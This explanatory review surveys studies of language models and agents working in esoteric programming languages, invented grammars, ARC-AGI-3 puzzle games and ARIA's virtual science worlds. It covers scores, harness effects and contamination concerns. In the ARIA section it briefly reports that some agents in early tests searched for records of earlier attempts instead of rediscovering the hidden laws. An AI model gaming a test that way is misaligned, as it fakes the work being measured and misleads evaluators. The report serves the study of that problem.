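*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in five esoteric programming languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of symbols that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 684,596 projects carry the tag for Python, 2,028 the tag for Brainfuck and 11 the tag for Shakespeare. By this count, the five languages are about 340 to 62,000 times rarer than Python. They also have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them.

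A Python program that prints a greeting is `print("Hello World!")`. This is the same program in Befunge-98:

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The text in quotation marks goes onto a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the top item. The programmer writes the text backwards so that the H ends up on top. Reading to the right, the computer copies the top character (`:`), skips the comma (`#`) and examines the copy (`_`). If there is a character, the computer reads back to the left, prints the character at the comma, skips the colon and turns right again at the `>`. When the stack is empty, it continues to the `@` and stops. The comma works only on the way back, so anyone who reads the line from left to right like ordinary code will misunderstand it.

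The 80 problems range from adding two whole numbers to standard exercises such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Each model received documentation for the language and had to write a program that passed six tests. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. From the documentation alone, GPT-5.4 solved two problems each in Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare, and none in the other languages. When it could revise each program up to five times after seeing what went wrong, it achieved its best result, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. Outside Python and JavaScript, no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels.

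Worked examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report that adding three solved problems to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Their results table implies a gain of only 0.25 points, with the five models' combined total rising from 26 solutions to 31 in 2,000 attempts. The listed examples also share their titles with three test problems, so a model that copied them should have solved three problems in each language, but no model solved any in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra write that the examples gave away no solutions to test problems, so it is unclear how they scored these three.

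Examples have helped in other studies. GPT-4 got most base-9 sums right after seeing 16 examples. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) covers four other esoteric languages. In one of them, Pyth, a few checked solutions to similar problems raised accuracy from 16.67% to 30.82%. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference from their own results to Pyth's similarity to Python, from which it derives, because a model can use what it knows about Python to interpret Pyth examples. Another possible reason is that their own three examples showed only basic operations, while the Pyth examples were close to the problems the model had to solve.

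The models' errors varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs could start running, and the most common error was a wrong answer. In Whitespace and Unlambda, nearly every program broke the rules of the language. Even when told to write Whitespace using only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models added visible text, such as an English introduction.

### The same languages with a computer to work on

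Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session per language and could reuse what it had written earlier. It could test programs any number of times on an interpreter, the software that runs the code, but could submit only three attempts at each problem. After each submission, it received the number of hidden tests passed, but not the tests themselves. The experimenters left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

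The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved. The top row gives GPT-5.4's best result in each language from the March study.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March study | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
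| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Two further sessions for each agent and language gave almost the same scores, never more than two problems apart. The gaps between agents are much larger than on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in popular Python projects, where all six score between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 is less than three points behind Opus there, but averaged 11% in the odd languages while Opus averaged 87%. So agents that score similarly on familiar work can differ greatly in how well they adapt. The odd languages may exaggerate the difference, though, because many of the problems involve reading and printing numbers, and an agent that gets those two routines working can reuse them for the rest of the session.

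Opus's solution to one of the first Brainfuck problems shows how the strongest agents managed this. The problem is to add two whole numbers, which is awkward because input arrives one character at a time and each memory cell holds only values from 0 to 255. The program has to turn characters into digits, add them column by column with carries, handle minus signs, and turn the result back into characters. Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test.

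In Python, Opus could give the memory cells names and write a function for each operation. Suppose the Brainfuck program is at cell 3 and the carry is in cell 8. The function for moving to the carry works out the distance and outputs five `>` symbols, so Opus no longer has to keep count. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. They did not suggest it in their instructions, yet GPT-5.4 developed a similar set of functions.

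Opus also combined the functions it had built. In a separate session with looser rules, it had to find the least common multiple of two numbers. It had already worked out how to find a greatest common divisor and how to multiply, so it planned to compute

*a* ÷ gcd(*a*, *b*) × *b*

The least common multiple of 12 and 18 is 12 ÷ 6 × 18 = 36, where 6 is their greatest common divisor. Many textbooks give this formula, but Opus still had to combine the steps in a language where it could not reliably write even addition by hand.

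To find out how much metaprogramming mattered, the experimenters made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus's score fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. The choice of Python as the generator language mattered much less, since Opus and GPT-5.4 solved 63 and 77 problems with generators written in JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with Rust. The test may exaggerate the effect of metaprogramming, because the experimenters prevented it by removing the agents' ability to run shell commands, which the agents had also used for testing. Still, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with at most five in the March study, so some of its improvement must have come from other features of the agent setup, such as more room to work on each problem.

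Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Some received written advice to generate Brainfuck from Python, store numbers as decimal digits, and fix the generator instead of its output. Others received this advice and helper code taken mainly from Opus's work. The table again shows problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck: alone / advice / advice and code | Befunge-98: alone / advice / advice and code |
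|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 / 12 / 64 | 64 / 66 / 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 / 8 / 53 | 11 / 15 / 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 3 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, but the code raised Sonnet's score in Brainfuck to Opus's level. Evidently, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method but could not write the code it required. The code contained no solutions to test problems, but its routines for decimal arithmetic and printing numbers handled the hardest part of many Brainfuck problems. Haiku received the same code and still solved almost nothing. Similarly, allowing more test runs improved Opus's results in both languages and Haiku's in neither.

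### Is translation transfer?

An agent that writes Python has arguably avoided the unfamiliar language instead of learning it. It does nearly all its planning in a language it was trained on more than almost any other. It only needs to learn a short list of Brainfuck patterns, and the documentation supplied several of them, including how to clear a cell, copy one and add two together. The agents may also have seen other people's Brainfuck generators in training. Sharma and colleagues can't rule this out, and they avoid claiming that the languages were new to the models.

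But an agent that uses Python to generate Brainfuck still has to get the Brainfuck right. Each Python function has to output symbols that do what the function is named for, and the agent has to work out from failed tests which function is wrong. Programmers similarly built compilers to produce processor instructions from more readable code, so almost nobody writes those instructions by hand. We don't usually take this as a sign that those programmers didn't understand the processor.

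Writing generators, programs that output Brainfuck code, is also a clear case of transfer. The agents' skill at ordinary programming raised their Brainfuck scores, whether they wrote the generators in Python, JavaScript or Rust. This transfer is more impressive than converting a base-7 sum to base 10 because the agents had to build the converter themselves. Agents that play unfamiliar games also write tools and notes for themselves.

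The method requires a new language with exact rules, so that a program can generate text in it, and a quick way to check whether the result works. Many fields don't meet these requirements. A biologist with an unfamiliar type of slide, for example, has neither exact rules nor a quick check. All these models had also been trained on vast amounts of ordinary code, so they didn't have to learn about loops and variables from scratch. Teaching Python to a model trained only on text from before 1931 would be a stricter test of learning to program.

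### Rare or just difficult?

Brainfuck is hard for people too, since its designer aimed for the smallest possible compiler rather than ease of use. A model's low score might therefore reflect the language's difficulty rather than its rarity in training data. Low scores on base-9 addition could also reflect the difficulty of the task.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not explain why leading models score in the single digits. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open research problems, and these tasks are surely harder than adding two numbers in Befunge. Models also do well in Rust and other ordinary languages less common than Python. To show that the problems are feasible, Sharma and Chopra report that one of the two wrote solutions to most of them from scratch, using an interpreter and the documentation given to the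 models. They tested no other people and make no claim about how an average programmer would do.

This reply is only partly convincing. Finding the clever idea that solves an Olympiad problem is a different skill from writing thousands of Brainfuck symbols without a mistake, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Rust is more common than Brainfuck and also closer to Python in design. The author who wrote the solutions could keep testing them until they worked, but the models in the March study could not.

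Rarity also predicts scores poorly within the group. Whitespace has about a sixteenth as many tagged projects as Brainfuck, but every agent did at least as well in Whitespace as in any other language. Sharma and Chopra had linked the complete failure in Whitespace to the lack of training text. GPT-5.4 then solved all 80 Whitespace problems once it could use a computer, so it must have been able to learn the rules. It had probably failed mainly because it could not write a long string of invisible characters directly. Before attempting the first problem, Opus wrote a small Python program to produce these characters.

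Low scores without tools are therefore weak evidence that models cannot learn rare languages, and better evidence that they cannot write long, fragile programs in one attempt in a notation that was rare in their training data. Sharma and Chopra suggest separating the effects of rarity and difficulty by inventing small, equally complex languages and training models on different amounts of each.

### Languages invented for a test

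Researchers have tested models on invented languages, though without controlling the models' training. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated random grammars and asked models whether a string of symbols followed the rules. In one small example, a sentence S consists of A then B, A consists of C then D, and B consists of E then F. C, D, E and F stand for the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively, so "t43 t51 t66 t72" is a sentence and "t51 t43 t66 t72" is not.

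The 200 grammars had up to 500 rules for combining parts, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. Guessing would get 50% right. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell close to 50% on the largest grammars.

Every grammar was equally new, so novelty can't explain why the models handled small ones and failed on large ones. The amount of work can. A standard method for checking a string takes a number of steps proportional to

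*G* × *ℓ*³

where *G* is the number of rules and *ℓ* is the length of the string. Making the string ten times longer multiplies the work by a thousand. The models should have reasoned for much longer on long strings. Instead, the length of their reasoning peaked at strings of roughly a dozen symbols or fewer and then declined, although they had used only about a tenth of the tokens available. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, the decline came as the models stopped applying the rules and began to guess from features such as the length of the string.

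Petty and colleagues tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, and the models had to do all the checking in writing. A short computer program can do this checking reliably, and an agent like those that wrote Brainfuck generators could probably write one. *RELIC* is good evidence that a model may understand new rules and still not apply them for long enough, but it is much weaker evidence about what a current model with an interpreter could do.

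Models in *RELIC* receive the rules and have to apply them. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) instead had models infer the rules from examples. Their languages use only the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. Each language is defined by a machine with three internal states, and each letter moves the machine from one state to another. After every letter, the machine outputs a 1 if the sequence so far is in the language and a 0 if it isn't.

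Suppose the language contains every sequence with an even number of *a*'s. The output for "abaca" would begin *a*0 *b*0 *a*1 *c*1, and after the final *a* it would be 0, because there are now three *a*'s, an odd number. The models saw 30 letters with the first 29 outputs and had to predict the 30th. Gupta and colleagues compared them with a simple counting program, which looks for earlier occurrences of the last three characters and predicts whatever most often followed them.

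The counting program got 91.1% right, more than any model. GPT-5 got 83.6%, less than several open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But GPT-5 could work out the particular rule when the prompt explained what kind of rule to look for. Told that a three-state machine had produced the sequence, it got 96.7%. That was about as well as the evidence allowed, since an exhaustive search through all possible machines got 96.4%.

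The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the counting program's author had also built in what kind of pattern to look for. GPT-5 was also tested on only 30 languages. The hint was less reliable on another task, in which the model had to complete a sequence so that it belonged to the language. GPT-5 scored 77.9% without a hint, 66.0% with a technical description of the machine, and 87.5% with the same information presented as a puzzle about a house with rooms and portals. The counting program scored 89.6%. How well GPT-5 used an unfamiliar rule evidently depended on how the rule was worded, as one would expect from the coverage view.

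Random sampling doesn't guarantee that the languages are new. Gupta and colleagues point out that there are only 78,786 machines of this size, and some of the languages, such as the set of strings with an even number of *a*'s, are textbook examples. They chose small machines to keep the tasks simple. With larger ones, the language would be much less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

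### Learning a human language from a book

Human languages provide rules and examples together. As Petty and colleagues recount, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) proposed giving a model a full description, such as a reference grammar, of a language that was not in its pretraining data, and asking it to translate. They tested this on Kalamang, which has few speakers and almost no presence on the web. A model with the grammar book in its prompt could translate Kalamang to some extent, which looked like learning a language from its rules, as a linguist might.

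A grammar book also contains many sentences with their translations, and later experiments found that most of the benefit came from those sentences and little from the explanations. If the book explains where the verb goes and gives twenty sentences with the verb in that place, the model can imitate the sentences without using the explanation. This is still useful in-context learning, but it depends on having an example similar enough to the sentence being translated.

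Despite this finding, models can use some explanations. They followed the rules of small invented grammars, and one sentence about three-state machines was enough to change GPT-5's results. A reference grammar is far longer and less exact, and is written for readers who know linguistics. Translations are also hard to score when few people can check them, which is one reason Petty and colleagues used invented grammars.

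Many organizations have private programming languages and file formats that no public model has seen. A library of tested code and a quick way to run new programs would probably help these organizations more than a longer manual. Advice alone did little for the weaker agents in Brainfuck, and three basic examples did little for the models in the March study. Working code and an interpreter helped much more, if the agent was strong enough to use them.

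## Can models work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions?

The agents that wrote Brainfuck programs had documentation for the language and a clear description of each problem. In the latest ARC-AGI test, a model plays games with no explanation of the rules, the controls or how to win. François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series to measure how well a system learns something new when its existing knowledge is of little use. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the latest test. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with one harness but not with another.

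### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one solution doesn't help much with the next.

Making models larger did little by itself to raise scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores stayed around 34% until early 2024, while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. GPT-4o scored 5%. Reasoning models overtook the earlier systems in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, as Chollet noted in the comment that Willison reproduced.

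ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without reasoning scored 0% and those with it scored in the single digits. The team that won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the old puzzles got 3% on the new ones, according to The Decoder. By December 2025, the best verified commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize data cited in Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026*. Three months later, The Decoder described both sets of puzzles as effectively saturated.

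### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Its designers built 135 games by hand, using a process described in the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions are no advantage. In the official prompt, the model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and is asked for an action.

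The player has to discover what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In one public game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. The first level of each game is easy enough to finish by luck. Later levels add elements that the player must combine with the earlier ones.

The designers tried to make acquired knowledge useless. The games rely only on a basic understanding of objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures with goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. For instance, if each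 game needed its own 400-line program, they would be too similar if a joint program could solve both in 400 lines or fewer.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. Across all the candidates, 486 people made 2,893 attempts, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "humans score 100%", which means that each game can be solved by some people without special training, though a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) analyses the play records and puts the average tester at 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the average must be below 100% because many testers failed to finish.

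### Counting actions

A player who tries enough combinations of moves will eventually finish some levels without understanding them. In a trial contest in 2025, the winning entry was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture, and then searched among them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC Prize therefore scores each level by how many actions the player needed:

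level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took, and *h* is the human baseline, which ARC Prize sets at the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a model that takes 100 actions and scores 1%, but on the official leaderboard that model would score zero. A full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions, and this model would be stopped at 50.

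Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which can't make up for unfinished levels. The overall score is the average over all games.

Models that play very differently can get the same overall score. A model would score about 30% if it finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or if it played three games in ten perfectly and failed completely at the rest. ARC Prize's observations suggest that leading models are closer to the second case. They tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game, but to make no progress until then.

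### Scores from March to December 2026

The table shows scores on hidden games. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, while the adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and managing long conversations.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | not reported |
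| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results the foundation released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its adapter.

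The spring models failed in ways that fit the coverage view. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared 160 replays and reasoning records with a correct strategy for each game. The models often noticed what an action did but not why it mattered. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew after four moves that one key turned the bucket, and after six it had seen another key dip the bucket in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

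The models also misidentified new games as any of many familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Completing a level could reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It never recovered in the next level, which required the real mechanic, which involved pushing and matching shapes.

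### What the models could remember

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its 7.8% score puzzled OpenAI. When staff looked at its attempts, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

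The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation had room for at most 42 screens. The model could easily lose the part of the conversation in which it had discovered a rule.

OpenAI changed both features in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and used compaction, summarizing old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model's weights did not change, and the new settings contained no advice about the games.

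Astra shows a still larger effect. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best result, 99.9%, came at a lower setting. With reasoning set to "none", ARC Prize measured 35.2% and 96.7%. If that setting turns off private reasoning, preserved reasoning can't explain the gap of over 60 points, and better handling of the long record of moves probably explains much of it. Oddly, Astra scored lower in the standard harness with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none. Perhaps without private reasoning it did more of its thinking in visible replies, which the standard harness carries forward.

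These results are among the clearest examples of the graded view, in which a model can solve stranger problems under better conditions. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to stay in its context or notes, and deleting its reasoning removes part of what it has learned. The adapter's score therefore seems the fairer measure of learning, provided that the settings are general.

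Chollet similarly considers harnesses off limits if they are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He accepts general settings available to all customers, as long as testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

A custom harness may contain strategy that people worked out for the model. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. So the model could read the screen and control a game well enough to win, but the researchers' strategy did not suit every game.

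NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%. A perfect score on these games means little by itself, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% just by replaying human players' moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the harness does not explain most of the progress between models. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right, and the article calls the result with the standard harness an enormous jump.

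### How GPT-6 Astra played

With its adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

The comparison counts only actions that affect the game, not thinking between moves. A model can think without a time limit and predict the results of a hundred moves before making one. People could also think between moves, but they had a limited session and no scratch pad. Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but its run at this setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted.

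Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand. In one note, it planned three changes in a fixed order: `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colors of two mechanisms. Another note, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, records where on the screen to click for each operation. In a different game, `P=(24,20), empty, facing west` gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but less precisely.

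Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra in July, including equations for reflections. For example, if a mirror is at column 30 and an object is at column *x*, its image is at column 60 − *x*. A player who knows this can predict where every image will be without using an action to find out.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools, as the coding agents did with Brainfuck. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The last program directly tested whether Astra had understood the rules, because a wrong rule would produce wrong predictions.

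The notation and tools suggest that skills from mathematics and programming carried over to the games. They are also evidence that Astra was doing more than matching each game to the most similar one it knew, which the spring models had often done. But a developer could have taught it these habits through reinforcement learning on similar games.

### Practice on similar games

The grid puzzles show how practice can undermine such a test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in training. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning.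 A puzzle that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen may then resemble one the model has practised.

Faisal reports that in December 2026 a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that even a small model can do well on the test with narrow practice. The score is close to the best commercial model's a year earlier, although the two models may not have faced the same puzzles.

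The best evidence of targeted practice on the games comes from Claude Opus 5, the first Claude Opus model Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

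Ning said that this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve on Witness overall, but by a smaller amount. This looks consistent with the graded view, which predicts large gains on the kind of game that developers were probably targeting and smaller gains on similar games.

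ARC Prize made 25 games public and kept 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so a model can't succeed on them by memorizing the public games. The 55 games used to test commercial models could still leak, because ARC Prize has to send the screens to each company's servers. The technical paper acknowledges this small risk, so ARC Prize's statement that "these games can't be memorized" is slightly too strong for those 55. There is no evidence that any company has trained on them.

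The contest removes this risk because the systems run without internet access. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tested ideas with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The entry did not train any weights on the test games. So a system can score highly on secret games without a leak or a leading commercial model.

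But people built these systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices. Keeping the games secret can't prevent this, or prevent a company from training a model on thousands of similar games. All 135 games share a grid, a small set of controls, a level structure and a few basic ideas about objects and space. Practice on other games like these could teach a model how to explore, what goals to look for and when to give up on a theory. The model would still have to work out the particular rules of each hidden game.

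Tests in other formats would help separate broad learning from skill at this genre. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a small test, a text-based dungeon in which the player has to figure out an unexplained crank that controls a rotating room. Opus 5 was the first model to finish it with his harness. This is some evidence that its gains extend beyond colored grids, but it comes from only one dungeon, and James had adjusted the harness the night before.

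Practice on similar games probably contributed to Astra's score, but outsiders can't measure how much while OpenAI keeps its training tasks secret. The model still had to learn new rules in nearly every game, and it did so in fewer moves than most people needed. A score for Astra on Witness, or on another private set of games with different controls, would show how much of that ability depends on the format.

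### What the games leave out

In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

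The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one clean observation can settle a question. They are also closed, with a fixed set of mechanics and a definite way to win, and the designers have checked that people can find it. A scientist or a manager, by contrast, often has noisy evidence and no guarantee that a solution exists.

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

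### Hidden laws and invented instruments

An experiment by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, resembled scientific research more closely. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested the claim that models can find only simple consequences of rules they have already seen. They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden laws, which differed from those on Earth, so ordinary scientific intuition could mislead the models.

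A model investigated each world with three to six fictitious instruments, some for changing things and others for measuring them. It worked within a harness called Albert, which divided the research into roles. After an initial exploration, a "theorist" proposed competing hypotheses and experiments, a "director" chose one, and a "technician" carried it out. When the records grew too long, a "chronicler" summarized them. The cycle continued until the director decided to submit a theory or 24 hours had passed.

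GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the laws. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five laws, and some laws were not found by any model. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 only weeks earlier. The contrast suggests that its low score reflected the conditions of that test as well as a weakness at inferring rules. Albert provided the model with a record of its experiments, instructions to look for laws and instruments with defined functions, and set no limit on wasted experiments. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model had to find the goal itself, and it lost its reasoning after each move.

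The scoring was generous in other ways. Each model had three runs in each world, and only the best one counted. Wrong laws were not penalized, so a theory with three true laws and two invented ones scored the same as a theory with only the three true ones. But partly correct laws earned no credit. Language models graded the theories, and people checked many of the grades.

Rowstron and Chadha keep the details of the worlds secret so that the laws don't end up in training data. They also had to keep the runs separate, because in early tests some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the laws. They worry, too, that worlds designed with the help of language models may suit the way those models reason.

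A second test at ARIA gives some reason to be cautious about harnesses. The models had to mix 40 ingredients into a material with the best possible properties, using noisy measurements, and were penalized for each experiment after the first 15. Some could write code, some could carry general lessons from one run to the next, and some could do both. On their own, these additions helped surprisingly little. With code, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average and tended to write small scripts. Gemini 3.1 used about 159, found better materials, and often hit limits on time or computing power. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapter raised Astra's overall score at every reasoning setting, but ARIA's results suggest that access to code helps only if the model judges well how to use it.

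The models' discovery of the hidden laws is good evidence that a model can go beyond the rules it learned in training, at least when it can experiment. It is weaker evidence that a model can form new concepts. The laws were unfamiliar, but the models already had the concepts of a chemical reaction, a gene and a controlled experiment, which people had worked out and written down.

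## What can models trained only on old text do with later ideas?

To find out what a model can do without a concept, researchers have to keep that concept out of the training data. A cutoff date does this more reliably than a filter, and it is the cleanest control researchers have for excluding a whole field. For example, a vintage language model trained on text from before 1931 has no Python in its training data, because no Python programs, manuals or forum posts existed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge.

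### talkie and its modern twin

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a vintage model with 13 billion weights, which they describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation, so that the two models differ only in their training text.

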